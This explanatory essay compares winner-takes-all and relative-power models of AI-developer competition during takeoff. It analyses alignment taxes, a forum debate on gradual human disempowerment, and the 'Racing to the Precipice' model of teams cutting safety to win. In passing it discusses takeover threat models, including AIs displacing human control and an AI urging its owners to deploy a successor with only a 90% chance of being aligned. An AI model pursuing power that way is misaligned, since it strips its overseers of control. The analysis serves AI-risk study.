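# Winner-takes-all and relative-power models of competition during AI takeoff

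## What is meant by winner-takes-all and by a shift in relative power

Winner-takes-all models and relative-power models are two ways of describing what AI developers, and the states behind them, stand to gain or lose from being ahead or behind during takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Some writers expect takeoff to last weeks and others decades. In a winner-takes-all model, the group that is ahead at some decisive moment gets the whole prize and every other group gets nothing. A relative-power model gives each group a share of total influence and describes how that share rises or falls over time.

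The difference matters most to a developer that is thinking of slowing down for safety. Building an AI that does what its owners want can take extra time or money, or reduce the system's performance, and this burden is usually called the alignment tax, or safety tax. *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, describes a range from no tax, where nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, to a tax so high that alignment destroys all of the system's performance. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, separates performance taxes, development taxes (researchers, computing power, pay for human feedback) and time-to-deployment taxes. Leike reports that OpenAI's alignment training took about nine months for GPT-3, and that the company could later do the same job in about three.

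A developer's lead is the time by which it is ahead of a rival, and delays reduce it. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) imagines a control method that takes six more months to design and test once the rest of the AI works. A developer with a year's lead could do that work and still finish first, but one with a month's lead could not, and Bostrom worries that the lead would then pass to a less careful team.

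### Two payoff rules

Let $a$ and $b$ be the power of two groups, A and B, by whatever measure. Under winner-takes-all, B's payoff is 0 when $b < a$ and 1 when $b > a$. Under the relative-power rule, B's payoff is its share, $b/(a+b)$.

The two models give different results when a developer gives up some power for safety. Suppose A has 80 units of power against B's 20 and gives up 10 of them to make its AI safer. Under winner-takes-all, A loses nothing because it is still ahead. Under the relative-power model, its share drops from 80% to about 78%. Now suppose A has 51 units against 49 and gives up 3. Its share falls only from 51% to 49.5%, but under winner-takes-all it loses everything. So under winner-takes-all, a modest sacrifice makes either no difference or all the difference, depending on the size of the lead, while under the relative-power model it always reduces the developer's share,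 but usually only slightly. Bostrom's argument about slack follows the winner-takes-all model. If a safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, a developer in a close race would lose the lead by using it, whereas a front-runner with a large enough margin could use it for a while, perhaps long enough to bring about global coordination.

In practice nobody knows exactly how far along the rivals are, so the sudden jump from getting nothing to getting everything becomes a gradual rise in the probability of winning. A 49% chance of everything has the same average payoff as a certain 49% share, but a group that mainly fears ending up with nothing would much rather have the share.

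The usual reason to expect a step is what Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls a decisive strategic advantage. A participant in Katja Grace's online reading group on the book (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014) gives the definition as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Whoever has that can turn a lead in one technology into control of everything else. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence will confer a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with that of nuclear weapons, and that every month of lead will matter for safety too. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026), a formal analysis of when AI developers publish their models, also assumes a winner-takes-all research race.

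*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo 2020) describes how the form of takeoff determines what competitors compete on. In the first scenario, a single lab's system improves very rapidly past some threshold, by enough to give its owners a decisive strategic advantage. Control of the future then depends mostly on who finishes first, so a project whose system is twice as capable at half the price loses if it takes 100 days longer to build. In a gradual takeover, billions of AI agents come to dominate the economy over several decades and nobody holds most of the power. Being early hardly matters there, and projects compete on cost and performance. In a third scenario, several powerful factions spend a decade in mostly cold conflict, and the one with the cleverest strategy wins even if it is poorer. This scenario has a slow takeoff and a single winner, so a slow takeoff does not by itself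 guarantee that everyone keeps a share of power.

### What counts as power

A rival's share depends on what is measured. Computing power, economic output, the capability of the best models and military force are all reasonable choices, and the same rivals can have quite different shares under each.

Whether the United States or China appears to be ahead in AI, and by how much, depends on what is measured. Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten in late 2025, divides the race into computing power, models and applications. Alexander estimated that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, or about 91% of the two countries' combined total. He expected it to add 31 times as much as China in 2026 without chip smuggling, or ten times as much with it. He thought the tenfold advantage amounted to a lead of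 one to two years, or between half a generation and one generation of models. In applications, such as AI in factories and drones, he thought China was more likely to dominate. Someone who believes that raw model capability will decide the race would see American dominance in these estimates, while someone who believes that robots and weapons in the field will decide it could see Chinese dominance.

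A project's power relative to the rest of the world depends on how power is measured, as an exchange in Grace's reading group shows. The group discussed how far a project with a billion-dollar budget would have to multiply its productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, and one suggested figure was 10,000-fold. One participant thought this too strict, since a project need only overpower the relevant armies, not outproduce everyone. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano answered that even a 10,000-fold increase would leave the project with a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought a sudden change in which resources matter was a more likely route. If AI research capacity quickly went from a small part of the world's resources to most of them, a company's share of those resources could jump from 0.01%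 to 90% without it having built anything new. Christiano thought such a jump not too likely, and harmless if slow.

Takeoffs also differ in who holds the power. In October 2024 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, proposed placing takeoffs on a spectrum instead of sorting them into fast and slow. The spectrum runs from concentrated takeoffs, inside one organisation in one country, to distributed ones, spread over many organisations and countries. The contrast fits the two payoff rules fairly well, since winner-takes-all suits a concentrated takeoff, while a distributed one leaves many groups with shares worth tracking. In a talk the same month, *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo (2024) linked worries about small actors, such as terrorist groups, to decentralisation and worries about large actors to centralisation.

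In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, Matthew Barnett (2024) replied that Ngo's terms were too ambiguous on their own. Barnett distinguishes the concentration of development (who builds the best models), of service provision (who runs them for customers) and of control (who decides what the AIs do). A few firms might build all the leading models while many others host them, or a few might host them while billions of users direct them. In 2024, Barnett thought development was becoming concentrated, service provision was consolidating, and control was still spread widely.

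A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* objected that the kinds of concentration it distinguishes lead to one another. Whoever has the hardware and the software can cut everyone else off during takeoff, and the commenter expected that they would. Barnett answered that Amazon could in principle seize its cloud servers from the customers who rent them, but it depends on those customers' money and is bound by contracts and law. If a company did manage to take back control without losing much, Barnett said, observers would have been wrong all along about how concentrated control was. This preserves the distinction, but I think the commenter is closer to right in practice, because the restraint depends on customers being worth more to the host than the AIs' own labour, and that might stop being true during a takeoff. Winner-takes-all depends on this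 question, since a lead in development wins everything only if it leads to control.

### A single delay and a lasting handicap

Suppose that both groups grow exponentially, A at rate $g_A$ and B at rate $g_B$. The ratio of B's power to A's at time $t$ is then

$$r(t) = r(0)\,e^{(g_B - g_A)t},$$

and B's share of their combined power is $r/(1+r)$. If the two rates are equal, the ratio never changes, however fast both groups grow.

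Suppose A and B both grow at the same rate $g$. If B stops for a time $d$ and then resumes growing at the same rate, the ratio of B to A is multiplied once by $e^{-gd}$, which is a one-off reduction. If B instead keeps growing but at a rate lower by a fraction $k$, the ratio after time $t$ is $e^{-kgt}$ times its starting value and keeps falling towards zero, which is an ongoing reduction.

Suppose A and B start with equal power and A doubles its power every six months, so that $g$ is about 1.39 a year. If B starts growing six months late but at the same rate, it will have half of A's power, or a third of the total, permanently. A one-month delay would leave it with about 47%. If B starts on time but grows at a 10% lower rate, its power doubles about every 6.7 months, and the ratio of its power to A's halves every five years.

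| Years elapsed | B's share after one six-month delay | B's share with a 10% lower growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 47% |
| 5 | 33% | 33% |
| 10 | 33% | 20% |
| 20 | 33% | 6% |

The columns are equal at five years, and in general at $t = d/k$. The growth rate does not appear in this formula because faster growth makes both losses larger without changing which is worse on a given date. A developer that expects takeoff to be over in two years should worry more about the delay, while one that looks twenty years ahead should worry more about the handicap. Over twenty years B grows nearly 70-billion-fold, and its share collapses only because A grows about a trillion-fold. Forty consecutive doublings would be a lot for any real process, so the bottom row illustrates the direction of the effect and is not a forecast. The calculations also assume constant growth rates. Under superexponential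 growth, where the rate itself rises, the gap from even a single delay can keep widening.

The alignment tax could be either kind of loss. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, points out that people talk about safety in two ways that are hard to reconcile. Finding a solution to alignment suggests that spending on safety can stop at some point, while paying a safety tax suggests spending a steady fraction of resources forever. These two ways of talking match the two columns of the table only loosely. A group that always runs its AIs at 90% of the strength they could have, and improves them as fast as its rival does, takes a single 10% cut in its ratio. Its growth rate falls only if the missing tenth would have gone into further growth.

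Alexander estimates that the American safety rules under discussion would add 1–2% to the cost of training, which would turn a tenfold advantage in computing power into roughly a 9.8-fold one. If a tenfold advantage is worth a lead of one to two years, the rules would shorten that lead by about three days to a week. This would be a small, one-time reduction, even though companies would pay the added cost on every training run. Alexander allows that the cost could be ten times higher and that several such burdens could add up enough to tip a close race.

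Leike describes how a recurring cost could start to compound. In his example, AI systems do the alignment work for each new generation, and without a performance tax the work would take 1% of the new system's development cost. A 1,000% performance tax makes the work eleven times as expensive, but that is still only 11% of the development cost. This holds only if the next generation's performance tax is not much higher than the current one's. Otherwise the taxes compound from generation to generation, and the developer is in the right-hand column.

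### Technologies that nobody won

Alexander had earlier questioned whether there is a race to win in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, published on Astral Codex Ten. Edison grew rich from electricity, but the balance of power between countries did not change, and every developed country now has electricity. Benz and Ford did well out of cars, and Toyota later did too. Computers followed a similar pattern, and the centre of chip manufacturing ended up in Taiwan. If AI is this kind of technology, a country that falls behind can catch up by copying or stealing it.

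These cases all involve diffusion, the spread of ideas and technology from the leader to everyone else by publication, copying, trade, spying or hiring. The formulas above leave it out, and including it changes the result considerably. If B still grows 10% more slowly than A by its own efforts, but copying alone would halve the gap (in logarithms) every two years, B's share levels off at about 40% instead of falling toward zero. The two-year figure is only an illustration. How quickly laggards catch up is an empirical question, and it is the main point of dispute over lasting handicaps.

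Alexander makes an exception for nuclear weapons, which a country either has or lacks. When the United States built stealth bombers, its enemies had slightly worse planes, but when it built the atomic bomb they had nothing comparable, and a brief monopoly was enough to win the war. Alexander expects AI to be more like the bomber, because a country two years behind would have somewhat worse AI rather than none. This would change in a very fast takeoff, in which AI improves itself past some threshold and a country six months behind finds overnight that its rival has fusion and starships. Alexander is sceptical of this while computing power remains the limiting resource.

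If an AI jumps overnight from slightly above human level to godlike powers, its makers have no time to correct it at one level before it reaches the next. Being first matters most in this scenario, but the winner is also least likely to be able to control the AI. Alexander therefore objects to people who treat AI as an ordinary technology when discussing alignment but as a decisive race when someone proposes a delay.

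Alexander argues that the race might not be worth running even if the singularity is safe, because there would be so much wealth that its division would not matter as it does now, so long as whoever ended up in charge was not a sadist. This challenges both payoff rules, which treat 100% as worth far more than 10%. A group that would be content with a small share of an enormous total has much less to lose by slowing down, but it still has to be sure of getting that share. Under winner-takes-all, that depends entirely on the winner's goodwill.

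## Two teams, one of which keeps its humans in charge

In early 2025, LessWrong commenters discussing a paper on gradual disempowerment argued over this difference between losing ground once and losing it repeatedly. In the paper, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that humans could lose their influence over the economy, culture and politics a little at a time, until nobody could win it back. On this view, humans would lose control even if every AI did exactly what it was told. David Duvenaud, a co-author, defended the thesis in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in August 2025.

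One commenter, called the sceptic below, doubted that last step, arguing that if developers could cheaply get each AI to do what its owners intended, some humans would still hold most of the power. Shareholders, board members and officials all want to keep what they have, and they could ask their AIs how to do it. The sceptic thought handing decisions to AIs was fine as long as humans ended up spending the profits. A second commenter, who defended the paper's conclusion, answered that once AIs can hold the equivalent of a human meeting in seconds, an organisation that waits hours or weeks for its people to decide will lose to one that doesn't.

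### The defender's model: only the stronger team survives

The defender then illustrated the argument with a simple model. Two teams of humans and AIs, A and B, compete. Both start with their humans in charge, and both decide whether the humans should stay in charge for the next week. The humans in A ask their AI to make A as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The humans in B ask for the same thing, but only if they are sure to stay in charge. Whichever team has more power at the end of the week survives. The defender predicted that A would survive, but that its humans would no longer be in power.

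A's AI can choose any plan open to B's AI, as well as the plans that B's condition rules out. Its best plan is therefore at least as good as B's, and strictly better if the condition reduces B's power at all. The size of the loss doesn't matter, because only the stronger team survives. A team that finishes with 99.9% of its rival's power disappears, just as one that finishes with half does. The model therefore doesn't show how much power a team loses by keeping humans in charge. It only assumes that the loss is above zero.

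Requiring B's AI to be sure that B's humans stay in charge also makes B give up more power. Suppose the AI has two plans. The first would leave B with 100 units of power and a 99% chance that its humans stay in charge, and the second would leave it with 90 units and no risk of their losing control. The requirement forces the AI to take the second plan. The sceptic suggested that the humans instead ask for as much power as they could expect to hold themselves. The first plan would then score 99 and the second 90, and B would give up far less to A.

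### The sceptic's revision: two companies and a random lead

The sceptic mainly objected to the survival rule, asking why both groups couldn't survive. The sceptic wanted to know how much B's power falls relative to A's over the week, and whether it keeps falling or falls only once.

The sceptic also moved the model from a single week to the start of takeoff and replaced the teams with two AI companies. Company A only wants the AI systems descended from its own to have power. Company B wants to maximise the resources that its humans can expect to control. Governments and everyone else do nothing. B's lead over A is a random number of months, spread evenly between −3 and +3. The random lead matters because, if the companies were exactly level and the winner took everything, B would lose everything by delaying a single day.

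The revision changed A's goals as well as the rules. In the defender's version, the humans in A want power for their team and lose control as a side effect. In the sceptic's version, A never wanted its humans to keep control. The sceptic noted that if the people at A did care about keeping control, they and B could in principle agree to slow down together, though the agreement might not work. The defender had earlier described the rise of ideologies that favour an arms race or even an AI takeover, which is some reason to expect companies like the revised A.

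If developers have already solved alignment, B's AI can seek power just as A's does, while deferring to its humans about the long-run use of resources and spending a tiny fraction of them on keeping those humans alive. The idea that B can copy A's strategy is close to Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, that a human group can copy any strategy of an equally resourced unaligned AI and gain about as much influence. B therefore loses almost nothing by keeping its humans in charge, and it wins nearly half the time even if the winner takes everything.

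If nobody has solved alignment, B has to spend something on it. The sceptic supposed that B stops for a month to work on safety, beyond whatever A does for commercial reasons, and that this gives B a 50% chance of success. Success here includes ending up with AIs that actively try to keep humans in power and to align themselves better, even if B has to get there by trusting an AI of doubtful reliability because it is in a hurry. With a delay of $d$ months, for $d$ up to three, B is still ahead with probability

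$$P(\text{B ahead}) = \frac{3-d}{6}.$$

B's chance is 3/6 with no delay and 2/6 with a month's delay. Multiplying 2/6 by the 50% chance that the safety work succeeds gives 1/6, a third of B's original chance.

That threefold drop has two causes. The delay cuts B's chance of finishing first by a factor of 1.5, and the possibility that the safety work fails cuts the result by a further factor of 2. The larger part of the loss therefore comes from the risk of failing to solve alignment, which would hurt B even if it had no rival. The sceptic similarly concluded that things go wrong in this case because B failed to align its AIs and the people at A didn't care about control, which is different from gradual disempowerment.

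Whether B should pause depends on the chance $q$ that B's AI would turn out aligned without the extra month, which the sceptic didn't give. B's humans have a $q/2$ chance of the prize if B keeps racing and a 1/6 chance if it pauses, so pausing is better for them only if $q$ is below 1/3.

### What the month costs in shares

The sceptic asked how relative power would change but calculated as if one company would win everything. The loss from a one-month pause looks much smaller when measured as a share of power. If both companies start level and double their power every six months, as assumed earlier, the pause lowers B's share once, from 50% to about 47%.

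The random lead hardly changes B's average share after the delay, which is still about 47% across leads from −3 to +3 months. The share ranges from 39% if B began three months behind to 56% if it began three months ahead. If the safety work succeeds half the time, B's humans can expect to control about 24% of the total, compared with 17% when the winner takes everything. Pausing is now worthwhile whenever $q$ is below 47%, compared with a third under winner-takes-all.

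The payoff rule has a bigger effect on how long B should pause. To show this, we can extend the sceptic's 50% by assuming that B has no chance of an aligned AI without any safety work, and that every further month of safety work halves the remaining chance of failure. These assumptions are only illustrative, because nobody knows how fast safety work reduces the chance of failure.

| Months of delay | Chance that B's AI is aligned | Chance that B's humans win everything | Share that B's humans can expect |
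|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 17% | 24% |
| 2 | 75% | 13% | 33% |
| 3 | 88% | 0% | 36% |
| 6 | 98% | 0% | 33% |

The best delay is about five weeks under winner-takes-all and about three and a half months under the relative-power rule, where even a six-month pause leaves B's humans with more than a one-month pause does. A developer that believes winner-takes-all applies will end its pause while its AI is still nearly as likely to be misaligned as aligned.

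These results depend on two figures, and the sceptic chose only one of them. The first is the range of possible leads. If the lead could be at most one month either way, a month's delay would leave B with no chance of finishing first. If it could be about 17 months either way, the delay would lower B's chance by only about three percentage points, the same amount by which it reduces B's share.

The second figure is the doubling time, and six months is slow for a takeoff in which AIs do the research. With a doubling every month, a one-month delay would cut B's share to a third, and with a doubling every week it would leave B with about 5%. At that speed, the relative-power model gives nearly the same answer as winner-takes-all. The sceptic's preference for shares matters most if growth stays moderate, and the case for treating a month's delay as minor weakens as growth speeds up.

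### A month once and a month every year

The sceptic thought the two sides disagreed mainly about how long the alignment tax would slow B down. The defender seemed to expect a perpetual tax, while the sceptic thought that accepting the delay once "gets you somewhere". In the share model, a perpetual tax keeps reducing B's relative power, while a one-off tax reduces it once. If B loses a month every year and both companies' power otherwise doubles every six months, B's power relative to A's falls by about 11% a year and halves every six years.

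| Years elapsed | B's share if it loses one month once | B's share if it loses a month every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 47% |
| 5 | 47% | 36% |
| 10 | 47% | 24% |
| 20 | 47% | 9% |
| 30 | 47% | 3% |

The two cases are identical in the first year, so B's first lost month doesn't show which one applies. The recurring loss hurts B much sooner under winner-takes-all than under the relative-power model. After three years B has lost three months, which uses up the largest lead it could have had, so it cannot win if the decisive moment comes then or later. Under the relative-power model, its share at that point would still be 41%.

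Whether B's tax is one-off or ongoing depends on whether its cost grows along with B. Suppose that B has power $b$, which would grow at rate $g$, but must set aside a fixed amount $c$ for keeping its humans alive and in charge. Then

$$\frac{db}{dt} = g\,(b-c), \qquad b(t) = c + (b_0 - c)\,e^{gt},$$

where $b_0$ is B's starting power. If A starts level and sets nothing aside, the ratio of B's power to A's approaches $1 - c/b_0$ and stops there. A fixed cost of 1% of B's starting power lowers the ratio by 1%, once, even though B pays it for ever. If the cost is instead a fraction of whatever B has, it lowers B's growth rate and the reduction is ongoing. The sceptic's picture of an aligned AI that seeks power like any other, asks its humans about the long run and feeds them implies a fixed cost. A rule that a human must approve every important decision implies a growing one, since a larger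 organisation makes more decisions.

The sceptic did not claim the one-time tax would certainly be enough. An AI might fail to align its successors, though the sceptic counted this as part of a single loss. The sceptic also found it plausible that AIs' values would drift without a substantial, long-lasting tax, but did not think the result would look like gradual disempowerment.

The defender first questioned what "solving alignment" means. It could mean that developers can trivially make an AI try to do what they intend. Such an AI might still offer to build its owners a successor that had only a 90% chance of being aligned but would make them win if it was. The defender expected people to say yes. Solving alignment could also mean that AIs are in a "basin", where they keep correcting themselves towards what humans want. The defender would describe this as cooperative inverse reinforcement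 learning, a formal game in which an AI starts out unsure what a human wants and learns it while helping. Real systems have limited computing power and can't play such a game perfectly, so the defender expected plenty of room for serious mistakes.

Whether B's humans should accept the 90% successor depends on the payoff rule. Using the sceptic's leads, suppose B can take the gamble now or wait a month for a successor that is certainly aligned. Under winner-takes-all, the gamble gives its humans a 45% chance of everything and waiting gives them 33%, so they should accept. If payoffs are shares, the gamble gives them an expected 45% and waiting gives them 47%, so they should refuse, though only just. The defender's prediction that people will accept is correct for owners who believe the winner takes everything, and may be correct even when that belief is mistaken.

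If a team accepts such an offer with every generation of AI, at a 10% risk each time, the chance that humans are still in control is 59% after five generations, 35% after ten and 12% after twenty. If the AIs are in a basin and the risk halves each time, from 10% to 5% and so on, the chance settles at about 81%. The sceptic's view of a single loss therefore requires the risk to shrink as AIs improve, while the defender's view of a perpetual tax assumes it won't. Neither commenter offered evidence about which is right.

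### Assurance

The defender's most specific reason for expecting a lasting cost was the need for assurance, meaning good evidence that an AI is aligned. The defender expected high-quality assurance to be extremely expensive even after somebody had solved alignment. Without this evidence, a developer would be irresponsible to trust even a perfectly aligned AI. The defender thought that rivals who decided their system seemed fine and released it would get ahead and win.

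This is a good argument that checking will keep delaying B, but it doesn't settle whether B will keep falling further behind. Suppose that each new AI takes a month to check. If B's researchers can start on the next generation while others check the current one, B stays one month behind A and its share stays at about 47%. If B has to finish checking before it can start on the next generation, the delays accumulate. With a new generation every year, B is in the right-hand column of the table above. With one every three months, it loses a third of its time, and its share falls to about 9% within five years.

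Once AIs do most of the research, the second arrangement is more likely, because B needs the current system to build the next one. Under the first arrangement, B would have to use an unchecked AI, which assurance is meant to prevent. That favours the defender. However, an AI that B already trusts could help check its successor, which might make each check faster. If checks speed up in step with everything else, they take up a constant fraction of B's time instead of a growing one, but the loss is still an ongoing reduction. It becomes a one-off reduction only if the time needed for checking shrinks faster than the time between generations.

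A also faces some of these costs. A company that releases unchecked systems risks having them fail its customers or turn against it. The sceptic's revised model leaves this out by assuming that A doesn't care who ends up in control. A company that did care would have to do some checking for its own sake. B's handicap is only the difference between the two companies' costs.

### A company that employs a human

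Another commenter asked about the cost of the humans themselves. Suppose two companies each spend $10,000 a month. One pays a human $5,000 and spends the rest on five automated workers, while the other spends it all on ten automated workers. An investor, the commenter argued, would back the fully automated company, which could then cut its prices, take the mixed company's customers and bankrupt it. This would happen even if alignment were solved and each company's AIs listened to their humans.

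If the human contributes nothing that an AI couldn't do, the mixed company produces five units of work a month at a cost of $2,000 each, while its rival produces ten at $1,000 each. If the rival cuts its price to $1,000, the mixed company takes in $5,000 a month, spends $10,000 and closes. To break even at that price, the human would have to do the work of five automated workers.

But the human's salary is a fixed cost. If the mixed company reached a thousand automated workers and still employed only one person, its work would cost $1,005 a unit, a handicap of half a percent. By the earlier formula, if both companies reinvested everything at the same rate and neither drove the other out, the mixed company would end up half the size of its rival, with a third of their combined total, and stay at that ratio. The bankruptcy in the commenter's example comes from the price war, which is a winner-takes-all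 rule for a single market and happens while the company is too small to cover the salary. A large company that kept a few owners and no human staff would have almost no handicap, but one that hired another human for every five automated workers would keep its handicap however large it grew.

The sceptic replied that none of this addressed the claim that keeping humans alive and in control is cheap. By the sceptic's estimate, feeding everyone costs about 1% of world output, and that share would fall as output grew. The other commenter objected that food is a low bar, and that keeping people as comfortable as they are now would take roughly 100% of today's output. Both can be right at different times. A group that paid that full cost at the start would have nothing left to grow with, while one that paid it after a hundredfold expansion would give up about 1% of its power. The dispute is therefore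 about the transition, when AIs are already cheaper than workers but the economy has not yet grown much. The commenter had made the same point in arguing that keeping humans alive would be relatively expensive for a while.

The sceptic conceded that nearly everybody might lose their jobs and that the typical person should not find the argument reassuring. The sceptic claimed only that some humans would keep control and could support the rest at little cost. A separate critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, similarly finds it hard to see how the leaders of states and the largest AI companies could lose power unless the AIs were misaligned. The other commenter took this to mean that power might end up with one to three people, and did not like it. In every calculation above, B can keep its share while most of the humans inside B lose theirs, because the models count B's humans as one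 group.

The commenter then applied the two-company example to states. A nation that spends everything on power might similarly outcompete one that pays its citizens a basic income. Whether it does again depends on whether the income is fixed or rises with output. If it is fixed at today's living standard and the payments begin after a hundredfold expansion, the paying nation loses about 1% of its relative power, once. If a fifth of everything that could have gone into growth always goes to citizens, and the rival's power doubles every six months, the paying nation's power relative to its rival's halves every two and a half years.

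## A race in which only the first developer is rewarded

The sceptic fixed B's pause at one month and asked what B would lose by it. In a real race, each side decides how careful to be while its rivals do the same. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models that decision for several teams racing to build the first powerful AI.

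### The rules

Each team has a capability $c$, which measures how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster and every team gets nothing.

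Suppose one team has capability 1.5 and safety 0.9, and another has capability 1.2 and safety 0.5. Their scores are 0.6 and 0.7, so the second team wins, although it is both less capable and less careful. The chance of disaster is 50%, compared with 10% if the first team had won.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1-e$ if a rival builds a successful AI. The number $e$ is the teams' enmity, and it runs from 0 (a team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that hate each other so much that they would prefer the disaster. A team's expected payoff is therefore

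$$u_i = \begin{cases} s_i & \text{if team } i \text{ wins,} \\ (1-e)\,s_{\text{winner}} & \text{if another team wins.} \end{cases}$$

The alignment tax in this model is a single deduction from a team's score. It can make the team lose the race, but it has no later effect because the model includes no period after the race.

### Two teams that know the gap between them

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap $D$. If the leader's safety is $s$, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety below $s - D$. By cutting just far enough, it gets an expected payoff of almost $s - D$. If it stays behind, it gets $(1-e)s$. Overtaking is worthwhile when

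$$s - D > (1-e)\,s, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad s > \frac{D}{e}.$$

The leader's own payoff is $s$ as long as it wins, so it wants the highest safety level at which the follower won't overtake:

$$s_{\text{leader}} = \min\!\left(\frac{D}{e},\, 1\right).$$

Armstrong and colleagues give this formula for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

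The teams could reach this point by small steps. Suppose the gap is 0.2, the enmity is 0.5, and both teams start at full safety. The follower cuts its safety to 0.79 and takes the lead, which raises its expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.79. The leader cuts to 0.98 to retake the lead, the follower cuts to 0.77, and so on until the leader is at 0.4 and the follower at 0.2. The follower's expected payoff would then be 0.2 whether it overtook or not, so it stops.

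For the same gap of 0.2, the result depends heavily on enmity.

| Enmity | Loser's payoff if the winner's AI is safe | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Follower's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 |

At an enmity of 0.5, both teams would be better off if the follower could promise not to overtake. The leader could then choose full safety, which would raise its expected payoff from 0.4 to 1 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.5. At an enmity of 1, the follower gets nothing either way, so it has no reason to make the promise.

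When enmity is below 1, the formula gives the safest of several stable outcomes. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader could also be stuck at a safety level of 0.3 because the follower had set its own at 0.1. Winning at that level would be worth 0.1 to the follower and losing is worth 0.15, so it has no reason to change as long as it loses. The danger could therefore be somewhat higher than the formula implies.

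### What a lower enmity means

The model is winner-takes-all only when enmity is 1. At any lower value, the loser keeps something. In *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, one participant described it as a race in which a safe winner gets everything. Another replied that the winner gets 1 and everybody else gets $1-e$, which could equally describe a world where the losers live as second-class citizens in somebody else's peaceful empire.

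Every losing team still gets $1-e$, however close the race was. Under the relative-power rule, by contrast, any gain or loss in a group's relative position changes its share. Lowering enmity shrinks the difference between the losing and winning payoffs, but the payoff still jumps from one to the other. Later models make this change gradual with a parameter called decisiveness.

Enmity can also be low because the teams fear disaster more, even if the loser keeps nothing. Enmity is the difference between winning and losing as a fraction of the difference between winning and disaster. If winning is worth 1, losing 0 and a disaster −4, losing is one unit worse than winning and a disaster is five units worse. Enmity is then 1/5, and a gap of 0.2 is enough for full safety.

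Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, make this fear of disaster a separate variable. They model two states that can either pause or race, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and the harm from a catastrophe can exceed the value of winning. If the harm is great enough, both states pause out of self-interest, even when the winner would take everything. If it is smaller, both may race, both may pause only if they trust each other, or the leader may pause while the laggard races.

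### More teams and more information

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum $\mu$. A high $\mu$ means that skill matters much more than corner-cutting. They compare three situations that differ in what the teams know.

If no team knows any capability, not even its own, all $n$ teams choose the same safety level and each has a $1/n$ chance of winning. Cutting safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ raises a team's chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $es$ more than losing. But it also makes the team's AI less safe by $\varepsilon$ in the $1/n$ of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at

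$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

again capped at 1. If each team knows only its own capability, stronger teams choose more safety. If every team knows every capability, the winner's safety is $D/e$, where $D$ is now the gap between the top two.

The following figures come from setting $\mu = 2$ in the paper's formulas. At this value, full safety reduces a team's progress by an amount equal to the average team's capability.

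| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows its own | If everybody knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every column. When capabilities are public, a larger field usually means a smaller gap between the top two teams. However, more teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. At $\mu = 4$ and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak.

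Less intuitively, the risk in this model is never higher when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and it is usually lower. The risk is also usually lower when each team knows only its own capability than when all capabilities are public. One exception is a race between two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and $\mu = 0.5$, where the risk is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if all capabilities are public.

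A participant in the LessWrong discussion doubted that learning about one's own progress would be dangerous. In the model, each lab chooses a safety level and keeps it until the AI is finished. A real lab whose managers came to believe that their next system could be catastrophic might spend far more on safety at that point, but only if it knew how far along it was. This seems right to me about a lab's own progress, but it is less persuasive about knowledge of rivals, since finding out that a competitor is close behind gives a lab a reason to hurry.

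### Promising to share the winnings

If low enmity makes the race safer, teams could try to lower it by agreeing in advance to share the prize. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that AI firms make a binding promise to donate part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous, for example more than 1% of world output. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add this promise to the race model. The winner gives away a fraction $\tau$ of the prize, and the firms regard a donation as worse than keeping the money but better than a disaster. Donation enmity $e_d$ measures how much worse, on the same scale as $e$. The race then works exactly as before, but with a lower effective enmity:

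$$e' = e\,\frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau e_d}.$$

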